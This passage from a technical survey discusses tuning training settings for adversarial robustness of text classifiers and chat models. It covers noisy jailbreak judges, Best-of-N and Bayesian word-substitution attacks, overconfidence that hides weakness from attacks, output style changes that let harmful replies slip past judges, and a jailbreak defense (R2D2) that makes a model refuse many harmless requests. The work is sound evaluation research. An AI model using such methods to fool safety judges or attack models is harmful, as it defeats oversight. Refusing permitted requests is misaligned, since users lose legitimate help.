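Part of that spread came from chat models choosing each word partly at random unless the sampling temperature is zero. Testing the same saved model twice therefore gives two different scores. Setting the temperature to zero removes this noise, but the training seed still matters, and most users run chat models at higher temperatures. For the fine-tuned Llama models, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of fulfilled requests, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single pair of runs could have shown a decrease.

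The result also depends on what the judge scores. For hate-speech requests, Fraser and colleagues measured both whether the model complied and how toxic its replies were. With more epochs, the Llama model fulfilled more unsafe requests overall, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech replies changed little. A search that minimized toxicity might therefore choose a different number of epochs from one that minimized compliance.

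Judges also make mistakes, and attacks make those mistakes more common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on replies from four chat models under five attacks. The full set has 6,642 labeled replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. This result overstates how often judges are wrong overall, because the human labelers saw only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. That filter removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But the remaining replies are the ones that determine the attack success rate.

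Some attacks benefit from these errors without being designed to. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. With a precision of 0.5, a reported rate of 60% becomes 30%. This correction needs new human labels for each type of model and attack, and it doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed.

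Harmful replies that the judge misses are the greater danger for a defender's search. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the output could raise the share of missed harmful replies by as much as 0.24. A search that tries many fine-tuning settings may find one that changes the model's style in this way. The measured attack success rate would then fall, and the search would favor that setting even though the replies were just as harmful.

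### The best of many noisy scores

Even a perfect attack and a perfect judge leave sampling error. If the true adversarial accuracy is $p$ and a trial attacks $n$ randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 inputs and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Tests of chat models often use fewer inputs. Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

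Choosing the best of many trials turns this random error into an upward bias. Suppose a search tries 40 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 40%, and that their measurement errors are independent. The highest of 40 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best configuration would appear to score about 47.5% even though its true accuracy is still 40%. The table gives the apparent best score for other sample sizes and numbers of trials.

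| Inputs attacked per trial | Standard error (points) | Best of 10 trials | Best of 40 trials | Best of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 47.5% | 50.6% | 52.3% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 45.3% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 42.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

Attacking the same inputs in every trial reduces this bias. If the sample happens to contain many easy inputs, all the scores rise together and their order changes little. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best of 40 trials on 200 inputs would appear to score 45.3% instead of 47.5%. All the scores could still be too high or too low, and the search could favor a configuration that suits those 200 inputs in particular.

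Differences between training seeds add to the error. If they contribute a standard deviation of 3 points, the total standard deviation rises from 3.5 to 4.6 points, and the best of 40 independent trials appears to reach 49.9%. Attacking more inputs doesn't reduce the error that comes from training. An engineer can get an unbiased estimate by retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds and attacking inputs that the search never used. To improve the choice of configuration, the engineer has to do this for several of the best configurations and reserve another set of inputs for the final estimate.

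### Overtuning

A score that is too high does no harm if the search still picks the right configuration. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) separate two effects in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the chosen configuration's score in the search and its performance on new data. Overtuning occurs when the search had a better configuration in the lead but replaced it with a worse one because of a misleading score.

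Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the configuration with the best search score after $t$ trials, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be the true error rate of configuration $\lambda$ on new data. Overtuning after $t$ trials is

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

Relative overtuning divides overtuning by the largest improvement any leader achieved over the first configuration, which is often the default. A value of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of its best gain. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a configuration worse than the first, which Schneider and colleagues call severe overtuning.

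The following invented search has three successive leaders.

| Leader found at | Adversarial accuracy in the search | Adversarial accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 (default) | 35% | 34% |
| Trial 12 | 42% | 40% |
| Trial 31 | 47% | 37% |

The meta-overfitting at the end is 10 points. The overtuning is 3 points, because the leader from trial 12 would have scored 40% on new inputs. Relative overtuning is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5, so the last change of leader erased half of the gain.

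Schneider and colleagues measured how often this happens in recorded searches from seven earlier studies. The searches used random search or fixed grids to tune models for accuracy and similar measures, without any attacks. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, but about 10% showed severe overtuning. These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test result, because dividing by a tiny gain gives meaningless values. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs showed some and over 15% showed severe overtuning.

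Overtuning was more likely with small datasets. In one set of experiments, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits of the data, cut the odds by more than a third compared with a single split. With 500 examples, a single split left only 100 for scoring. A robustness trial that attacks 100 or 200 inputs has similar sampling error, so the small-data results are probably the better guide to overtuning in a robustness search.

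Over 250 trials, two Bayesian methods were slightly more likely than random search to show some overtuning, but the overtuning was about a quarter smaller when it occurred. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate may smooth out some of the noise and steer the search towards regions where several configurations do well. They also recommend using the surrogate's predictions to choose the final configuration, instead of each configuration's single recorded score, though their Bayesian runs did not do this.

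Another remedy is to set aside separate data for choosing among the finalists. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this made results worse because it left less data for the search. That objection is weaker for robustness, where labeled test inputs are usually plentiful. Each trial uses few of them mainly because attacking them takes so much computing.

### How a search can exploit a weak attack

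Retesting on new inputs exposes a robustness score that was high by chance. But if the score was high because the attack was weak, it stays high when the same attack misses the same kinds of adversarial example on the new inputs.

Suppose configuration A has a worst-case accuracy of 20% and the attack misses adversarial examples for another 10% of inputs, so the measured score is 30%. Configuration B has a worst-case accuracy of 15%, but the attack misses them for another 40%, so the measured score is 55%. The search picks B, although A is more robust. A larger test sample and a better surrogate make it pick B more reliably, because B's accuracy under that attack is in fact 55%.

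Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how easily this can happen with text classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $l_i$ for each of its $C$ classes and converts these into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ changes how confident the model appears:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\exp(l_i/T)}$$

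A low temperature pushes the top probability towards 1, and a high temperature makes the class probabilities almost equal. Neither changes which class has the highest logit, so every possible input keeps its label, and the model's clean accuracy and true robustness cannot change.

Attacks that use the model's confidence can still fail. Suppose the correct label for a review leads the wrong one by 4 logits, and deleting one important word cuts the lead to 2. At a temperature of 1, the model's confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.881, so TextFooler can identify the word as important. At a temperature of 0.1, the confidence falls by only about two parts in a billion, and both values round to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Replacing that word and one or two others might still flip the label, but the confidence values no longer indicate which word to replace first.

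Raina and colleagues tried this on DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, using a standard dataset of film-review sentences. The table shows the model's adversarial accuracy as trained, after they made it overconfident, and after the attacker corrected for the overconfidence. Its clean accuracy was 88.96% in all three cases. BAE and PWWS are attacks that substitute words, and DeepWordBug changes characters.

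| Attack | As trained | Overconfident | Overconfident, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

The correction takes three steps:

1. Using clean examples with known labels, find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best match the labels.
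2. Apply that temperature to the model's logits and run the attack on the rescaled model.
3. Feed the resulting texts to the original model and count how many it gets wrong.

This usually restores the signal the attack needs. It worked less well on models that Raina and colleagues had made underconfident. For those models, they searched for the temperature that gave the lowest adversarial accuracy, which takes longer because it requires repeating the attack.

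A search that includes the test-time temperature would select settings that only make the model look robust. When Raina and colleagues varied the temperature, measured adversarial accuracy was lowest at moderate confidence and rose towards both extremes, so a search that maximizes it would move to one end of the permitted range. Adding clean accuracy as a second objective would not help, since temperature does not change it. The adversarial accuracy curve is smooth and easy for the surrogate to model, so Bayesian optimization might find the false maximum sooner than random search would.

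Ordinary training settings can also make a model overconfident, so leaving the temperature out of the search space isn't enough. One such setting is gradient normalization, which rescales the gradients during training. Adding it to standard training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 47.22%, and adding it to PGD training raised accuracy from 19.92% to 58.02%. After recalibration, the two models scored 18.79% and 17.73%. Without recalibration, turning on gradient normalization would therefore have looked far more valuable than any ordinary form of adversarial training in the comparison, the best of which gained less than 5 points under TextFooler.

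Training at a high temperature improves robustness, but part of the apparent gain can be false. The model learns to push its logits further apart to make up for the division by $T$, so without that division at test time it is extremely overconfident. Raina and colleagues therefore recalibrated the model before measuring robustness. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while clean accuracy fell by 1 point.

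Wang and Lin reported a much larger gain from the same idea. Training DeBERTa at a temperature of 10 raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 47.84% on the same film reviews. They ran the attack with default settings and do not mention recalibrating the model. The two studies used different temperatures and training details, so their results are not directly comparable, but much of the 38-point gain may be illusory. A search could avoid this problem by recalibrating every model before attacking it, and the basic correction needs only the model's outputs on clean examples.

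High-temperature training also made the results less stable. Raina and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±4.57 points at a temperature of 200, compared with ±0.48 for the same method at the normal temperature. The Gaussian process in the previous section assumes equal noise everywhere, so it would give too much weight to a single high score from the noisier region.

### Stronger attacks through Bayesian optimization

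An attack has its own settings, and the defaults may suit one model better than another. Mura and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to tune the fast minimum-norm attack on image classifiers. PGD searches for a damaging change within a fixed limit, whereas this attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. Before each new gradient step, it reduces the permitted change if the model misclassifies the current image and increases it otherwise.

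The researchers built 12 variants of the attack with different loss functions, optimizers and step-size schedules. They ran 32 trials for each variant on each model. They spread the first eight evenly over the search space and used a Gaussian process to choose the other 24, with a version of expected improvement that allows for noise. The score was the median size of the change needed to fool the model, so a smaller score meant a stronger attack. They then tested the three best variants on 1,000 images not used in the tuning.

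The targets were 12 models that other researchers had trained to be robust. With default settings, the attack left nine of them with accuracies between 63.5% and 74.4% on small images. The best tuned variant lowered accuracy by a further 2.1 to 3.9 points on these nine models, and by 1.9 to 2.6 points on the other three, which classify larger images. Tuned attacks also beat APGD, a strong form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on ten of the 12 models.

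Tuning the attack did not change the robustness ranking of the nine small-image models. A search using the default attack would therefore have picked the same model, but overstated its robustness. With the overconfident text classifiers, however, the attack's failures varied greatly between configurations. A weak attack may be enough to rank similar models, but it is risky when the search space includes settings that affect how well the attack works.

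A minimum-norm attack also provides more information than PGD, which gives accuracy at only one limit on the size of the change. Mura and colleagues recorded the smallest successful change for each image, so they obtained accuracy at every limit from a single run. The resulting curve shows when two configurations that tie at one limit differ at a smaller one.

Tuning an attack is less likely to mislead than tuning a defense, which can score well by luck. Any adversarial example the attack finds is real as long as the change to the input is within the rules. At worst, the tuned settings work poorly on new images and the attack misses more examples. The best settings differ between models, so the attack has to be retuned for each one, which is more practical for a few final candidates than for every trial.

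Text needs a different method, since it is discrete. The Bayesian attack in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* fits a Gaussian process to the versions of a text that it has already tried. For two versions $s$ and $s'$ of a text with $L$ words, the kernel is

$$k(s,s') = \sigma_f^2 \prod_{i=1}^{L} \exp\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[w_i \ne w_i']}{\beta_i}\right)$$

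The factor $\sigma_f^2$ sets the overall scale. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[w_i \ne w_i']$ is 1 if the two versions have different words at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. A small $\beta_i$ means that changing the word at position $i$ strongly affects the model's output. Unlike TextFooler's fixed ranking, these values change as results come in. Expected improvement then selects the next versions to try. For long texts, the attack works on one block of words at a time. Once it has fooled the model, it searches nearby for a version with fewer changed words.

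The table compares the attack with TextFooler on news articles and film reviews. Both attacks used the same synonyms. The LSTM is an older and smaller type of text model.

| Texts and model | TextFooler success | Bayesian attack success | TextFooler queries | Bayesian attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, BERT | 84.7% | 96.0% | 346 | 154 |
| News, LSTM | 94.9% | 98.5% | 228 | 142 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 89.2% | 95.7% | 115 | 67 |
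| Film reviews, LSTM | 98.2% | 98.2% | 72 | 54 |

On the news articles, 15.3% of BERT's correct answers survived TextFooler, but only 4.0% survived the stronger Bayesian attack. TextFooler therefore overstated both BERT's robustness and its advantage over the LSTM. TextFooler's success rate was 10.2 points lower against BERT than against the LSTM, but the Bayesian attack's was only 2.5 points lower. If a search had used TextFooler to compare the architectures, BERT's apparent advantage would have come largely from TextFooler's failure to find adversarial examples.

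The Bayesian attack also changed fewer words in the news articles given to BERT, an average of 18.9% compared with 24.9%, and needed fewer than half the queries. A trial with a fixed query budget could therefore attack more inputs and so reduce sampling error. Overconfidence should also be less of a problem, because the attack uses the difference between logits, which doesn't flatten out as probabilities do when they approach 1. Its result is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because in these tests the attack tries at most a few hundred versions of each text and takes its substitutions from one list of synonyms.

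## Balancing robustness against accuracy

A search that maximizes adversarial accuracy alone can select a useless model, even if that accuracy is measured perfectly. On a balanced test set, a classifier that labels every review positive scores 50% under any attack, so the search would rank it above the BERT model that Jin and colleagues retrained on TextFooler examples.

Nobody can jailbreak a chat model that refuses every request. *MixAT* (2025), which compares ways of training chat models against jailbreaks, reports a partial case of this with R2D2, a defense that trains on harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. R2D2 cut the success rate of plain harmful requests against the open model Zephyr-7B from 85% to 7.5%. But the model's score on harmless requests fell from 100% to 30%, and its score on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, fell from 98.8% to 33.6%.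 Its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, barely changed (56.2% to 56.1%), so measuring usefulness by MMLU alone would have missed the damage. Tuning for helpfulness can cause the opposite failure by eroding a model's safeguards, as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

A search therefore needs at least two objectives. Suppose it has found three configurations of a text classifier:

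| Configuration | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 20% |
| B | 87% | 32% |
| C | 84% | 46% |

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, so all of them are on the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. The front can include models that aren't useful. The classifier that labels everything positive scores 50% on both objectives, and it is on the front because its adversarial accuracy is the highest.

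### Adding the objectives together

The simplest method combines the objectives into one score, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_w(x) = w\,a_{\text{clean}}(x) + (1-w)\,a_{\text{adv}}(x)$$

The search can then use ordinary expected improvement. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* weights accuracy and robustness equally for image classifiers. In the example, C wins with equal weights, scoring 65 against 59.5 for B and 56 for A, but A wins if $w$ rises above 0.765. B never wins, though it comes closest at $w=0.765$, where it scores 74.1 and the other two score 75.1.

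A plot of clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy shows why no weighted sum selects B. Configurations with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the best configuration is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. At B's clean accuracy of 87%, the line from A to C is at an adversarial accuracy of 36.25%. B has only 32%, so it lies below that line, and any line moving outwards touches A or C last. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in their survey *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that no choice of weights finds a configuration on a part of the front that bends inwards.

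Whether this matters depends on what the user wants. The weights set how many points of adversarial accuracy are worth one point of clean accuracy, and a user for whom that rate never changes doesn't need B. But a user who cannot accept clean accuracy below 86% needs B or something like it, and the weighted sum can select only C, whose clean accuracy is too low, or A, which is much less robust. A tiny change in $w$ around 0.765 also changes the result's adversarial accuracy by 26 points.

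An engineer could match B's clean accuracy by randomly sending five-eighths of the inputs to C and the rest to A. The average adversarial accuracy would be 36.25%, higher than B's. However, an attacker who can retry would only have to keep resubmitting an input until it reached A.

### Setting a limit on lost accuracy

A user with a firm requirement can state it directly and maximize adversarial accuracy among the configurations that meet it:

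$$\max_x\; a_{\text{adv}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_{\text{clean}}(x) \ge L$$

If the limit $L$ is 86%, the answer in the example is B. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets such a limit for image classifiers by capping the loss of accuracy. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues limit the loss of usefulness.

Before a trial, the search doesn't know whether a configuration will meet the limit. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, fit one Gaussian process to the objective and another to the constraint. They multiply expected improvement by the probability that the constraint holds:

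$$\mathrm{EI}_L(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{clean}}(x)-L}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}(x)}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the predicted clean accuracy and its standard deviation. The rule measures improvement relative to the best configuration that meets the limit. According to *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015), Schonlau and colleagues first proposed this rule in 1998, and several groups later developed it independently.

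Suppose the limit is 86%, B is the best acceptable configuration so far, and the search is considering two candidates, D and E:

| Candidate | Predicted adversarial accuracy | Predicted clean accuracy | Expected improvement (points) | Chance of meeting the limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40 ± 5 | 86.5 ± 1 | 8.1 | 69% | 5.6 |
| E | 46 ± 5 | 84.5 ± 1 | 14.0 | 7% | 0.9 |

E promises the larger improvement, but the search tries D because E would probably miss the limit.

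The rule only works once some configuration meets the limit. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) describes a fallback of ignoring the objective and searching only for a configuration likely to meet the limit. For a text classifier, training without any defense will usually meet it, so that is a sensible first trial.

A more persistent problem is that the most robust acceptable configuration often lies right at the limit, and the rule halves the expected improvement of any configuration predicted to land exactly there. With several limits, the penalties multiply. *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024) warns that the combined probability of meeting all the limits can come close to zero at such points. The rule also treats clean and adversarial accuracy as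 independent, although both come from the same trained model and adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Measured clean accuracy is an estimate, so Gelbart and colleagues let the user set a minimum confidence that the true value meets the limit. If B's score of 87% came from 1,000 inputs, its standard error is 1.1 points, and the chance that its true accuracy is at least 86% is about 83%. Reaching 95% confidence with the same score would take roughly 3,000 inputs, which is practical because testing clean accuracy requires no attack. The engineer can also measure clean accuracy as soon as training ends and skip the attack if the model clearly fails. Because the surrogates are separate, the one for clean accuracy can still be updated with the trial's result.

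### Searching for the whole front

Assigning weights to robustness and accuracy, or setting a limit on one of them, forces the user to choose a trade-off before seeing which ones are available. The user can instead search for the whole Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither robustness nor accuracy can improve without reducing the other, and choose afterwards.

Knowles (2006), in *ParEGO*, does this by changing the weights after every trial. ParEGO first converts each objective into a loss $c_j$, rescaled to run from 0 for the best value to 1 for the worst. It then draws weights $w_j$ at random from an evenly spaced set and combines the losses:

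$$c_w(x) = \max_j\, w_j c_j(x) \;+\; \rho \sum_j w_j c_j(x)$$

The constant $\rho$ is small, originally 0.05. ParEGO recalculates this score for all past trials, fits a surrogate to the scores and uses expected improvement to choose the next configuration. It then draws new weights.

The maximum lets ParEGO find B. The lowest score is best, and with equal weights B scores 0.342 because it is mediocre on both objectives, while A and C each score 0.525 because each is the worst of the three on one objective. If the weight on clean accuracy runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, C scores best at four of the eleven weightings, B at three and A at four.

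These results depend on the rescaling. If one trial produces the classifier that labels everything positive, its 50% clean accuracy widens the range, so the difference between 92% and 84% shrinks from the whole range to less than a fifth of it. Equal weights then select C instead of B. In *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives*, Egele, Chang and colleagues (2023) combine random weights with a normalization designed to handle such outliers and a bound that steers the search away from configurations with too little accuracy. Karl and colleagues caution that even with good scaling, evenly spread weights may not produce an evenly spread front.

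Another approach measures the front as a whole. Its hypervolume, which with two objectives is an area, covers every pair of scores that some configuration on the front matches or beats, down to a reference point that the user chooses. With the reference point at 80% clean and 10% adversarial accuracy, the area in the example splits into three strips:

- From 80% to 84% clean accuracy, C sets the height at 36 points, which gives 144.
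- From 84% to 87%, B sets it at 22, which gives 66.
- From 87% to 92%, A sets it at 10, which gives 50.

The total is 260. Without B it would be 224, so B adds 36 even though no weighted sum selects it. For a new configuration with scores $y$ and a front $P$, the hypervolume improvement is

$$\mathrm{HVI}(y) = \mathrm{HV}(P \cup \{y\}) - \mathrm{HV}(P)$$

A configuration with 88% clean and 38% adversarial accuracy would add 36 to the hypervolume. One with 85% and 30% would add nothing, because B dominates it. If the surrogates gave a configuration equal chances of these two outcomes, its expected hypervolume improvement would be 18. The search runs the configuration with the highest expected improvement. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2020) made this calculation faster and extended it to include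 limits on other outcomes. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but for two it is tiny compared with training a language model.

The reference point needs to be chosen carefully. With a reference point of 80% and 10%, the classifier that labels everything positive adds nothing. With 40% and 0%, it would add 40, more than B does, which could steer the search toward similar models.

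Noise is a bigger danger. If each trial attacks 200 inputs, the standard error of B's adversarial accuracy is 3.3 points, about an eighth of the gap between A and C. In *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021) show that a few lucky scores can make the search waste trials trying to beat them, so the solutions it finds cluster in a few parts of the true front. Their method draws many plausible sets of true scores for the past trials, works out the front for each set and averages the improvement over all of them. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) uses this method to tune systems built on language models but does not test their resistance to attack.

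Useful evidence on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from image classifiers tuned with population-based training instead of Bayesian optimization. In *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023) trained 32 networks at once. Every two epochs they replaced the worst quarter with copies of networks from the best quarter and altered the copies' hyperparameters. When they ranked the networks by accuracy alone, robustness was poor. Ranking by a combined score, including ParEGO's randomly weighted one, did better but concentrated the networks in one part of the Pareto front. Ranking by Pareto dominance spread them along it. Their method also beat noisy expected hypervolume improvement, a Bayesian optimization method.

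Random search is a serious alternative to Bayesian optimization here too, since an engineer can run random trials and keep those that no other trial dominates. Karl and colleagues cite a comparison on fairness tuning in which random search beat ParEGO and two other Bayesian methods. In a broader benchmark, ParEGO matched or beat random search, but expected hypervolume improvement sometimes did worse than random search.

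### Several attacks in one score

Adversarial accuracy may itself combine several attacks. Making each attack a separate objective works poorly, because with many objectives almost no configuration dominates another and nearly everything ends up on the front. The usual alternatives are an average and a worst case. For $n$ attacks and $m$ inputs, let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $j$ correctly under attack $i$, and 0 otherwise:

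$$a_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_{ij}, \qquad a_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i s_{ij}$$

Worst-case accuracy counts an input as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. It can be far below the accuracy under the strongest single attack, because different attacks may succeed on different inputs. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider the worst case a more natural measure for security than the average across attacks, since a real attacker can pick whichever attack works. They find the average clearer for studying how resistance to one attack trades off against resistance to another. This trade-off can be severe. On a simple task they construct, no classifier has a lower average error across two types of attack than one that always gives the same label.

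The Zephyr-7B results in *MixAT* show how much the choice matters. The average below covers plain harmful requests and six jailbreak methods, and the worst case is the share of requests for which at least one of them worked. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Average success | At least one success | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| R2D2 | 21.1% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% |
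| Persuasive rephrasings (PAP-AT) | 22.1% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 56.4% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 17.1% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Perturbed internal layers (LAT SFT) | 18.6% | 52.5% | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| MixAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| MixAT with suffix attacks | 2.1% | 7.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% |

A large gain against one attack improves a defense's average score even when another attack still gets through. R2D2 stopped every suffix attack of the kind it trained on, but persuasive rephrasings still worked 65% of the time. CAT is slightly better than LAT SFT on average, but LAT SFT is 15 points better in the worst case. Yet LAT SFT's MMLU score is below the 25% that guessing would give, so either measure needs to be paired with a check on usefulness. The success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 test requests, so the 15-point gap would be a difference of six requests.

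The worst case takes less computation to measure, because once one attack succeeds on an input, the others don't need to be run on it. It is also more affected by a judge's false alarms, which add up over several attacks as they do over the repeated attempts of Best-of-N. Adding another attack can raise the measured success rate but not lower it, so worst-case scores are comparable only when they come from the same set of attacks.

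### Choosing one model

A search for the front produces several models, and the user has to choose among them. One way is to look for a knee, a point beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on the other. In the table above, with XSTest and the worst case as the objectives, four rows are on the front: no defense, PAP-AT, MixAT, and MixAT with suffix attacks. Moving from PAP-AT to MixAT reduces the worst-case success rate by 3.1 points for each XSTest point lost. Adding suffix attacks reduces it by only 0.4 points for each further point lost, and training takes about eight times as much computing. MixAT is therefore the knee, and a user without a firm requirement would probably choose it.

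Moving from A to B gains 2.4 points of adversarial accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and moving from B to C gains 4.7. The trade-off therefore improves after B, whereas it would worsen after a knee point. Anyone willing to move from A to B should want to continue to C, unless C falls below a required minimum for clean accuracy.

Luck inflates the scores on the Pareto front just as it inflates a single best score, so the chosen model needs to be retested on separate data. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes tests for users who need a guarantee on one objective. The tests keep one risk below a stated limit while minimizing another. An engineer could use them to cap the loss of clean accuracy and choose the most robust configuration that passes.

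## Which training settings change robustness

Searching over training settings is worthwhile only if some settings produce clearly more robust models than others. Researchers have looked for such differences in image classifiers, text classifiers and chat models, usually by varying a few settings by hand or over a small grid.

### Early results from image classifiers

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues trained image classifiers against PGD and varied two settings: the share of each training batch that they replaced with attacked images, and ε, the largest change the training attack could make to a pixel. They combined ten values of the share with five values of ε and trained each of the 50 configurations ten times to average out noise. They did this for handwritten digits and for photographed house numbers, keeping the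 test attack the same for each dataset.

Without adversarial training, adversarial accuracy was 17.6% for digits and 0.4% for house numbers, although both classifiers were over 99% accurate on clean images. Adversarial training helped a great deal, but the size of the improvement depended on both settings. Clean accuracy tended to fall as either setting increased. Adversarial accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply when both were high, probably because the networks were too small to learn from such heavily attacked data.

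On the house-number dataset, adversarial accuracy has several separate peaks and valleys when plotted against the two settings. Some may come from the plotting method, which fitted a smooth surface through only five values of ε. The best region also differed between datasets, and Duesterwald and colleagues concluded that no single choice of settings would work everywhere.

They then compared grid search, random search and TPE on the same two settings. TPE generally found good configurations in fewer trials, except at the start, when random search did best. After about 50 trials, all three methods were close to their best results. The researchers also ran searches with a cap on the loss of clean accuracy. They did not apply the cap during the TPE search, but afterwards discarded the configurations that exceeded it. The table shows the best configurations that grid search found in 50 trials.

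| Images | Cap on lost clean accuracy | Share attacked | ε | Adversarial accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | 0.86 | 0.49 | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| Digits | 1.6 points | 0.49 | 0.22 | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| House numbers | none | 0.48 | 0.049 | 40.0% | 70.9% |
| House numbers | 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 38.3% | 85.6% |

For house numbers, the cap raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by only 1.7 points. A search based on adversarial accuracy alone would have missed this trade-off. Under very tight caps, some runs of random search and TPE found no acceptable configuration.

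The best values of ε differed greatly between the two datasets, but so did the strength of the test attacks, which could change a pixel by up to 0.3 for digits and 0.03 for house numbers. In both searches without a cap, the best training attack was about 1.6 times as strong as the test attack. An engineer could therefore tune this ratio instead of ε, though two datasets are weak evidence for doing so.

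Ordinary training settings have smaller effects. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, changed one setting at a time in a small digit classifier that had no adversarial training. They measured the smallest change to an image that made the classifier label it as a different digit. The average size of this change was 2.28 with the original settings. Randomly hiding half of the input pixels during training raised it to 2.63, while switching optimizers lowered it to as little as 1.98. Combining the best value of every setting gave 2.58, no better than hiding pixels alone. Adversarial examples became slightly harder to make but still existed.

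### Defenses for text classifiers

Most defenses in Wang and Lin's benchmark have a setting that controls their strength. For adversarial training, it is the size of the perturbation to the word embeddings. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling far below a chosen level, so its setting is that level. For high-temperature training, it is the temperature. Label smoothing moves a share $\alpha$ of the target probability away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes:

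$$y_i' = (1-\alpha)\,y_i + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With two classes and $\alpha=0.2$, the model trains towards a probability of 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler attacks on four tasks: judging film reviews, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one science statement follows from another, and answering questions about everyday social situations. TAVAT is another form of adversarial training on embeddings.

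| Defense | Values tried | Film reviews | Paraphrases | Science statements | Social situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.80% | 6.09% | 42.80% | 57.98% |
| PGD | library default | 8.79% | 5.28% | 43.27% | 58.39% |
| TAVAT | library default | 9.23% | 9.97% | 46.38% | 62.33% |
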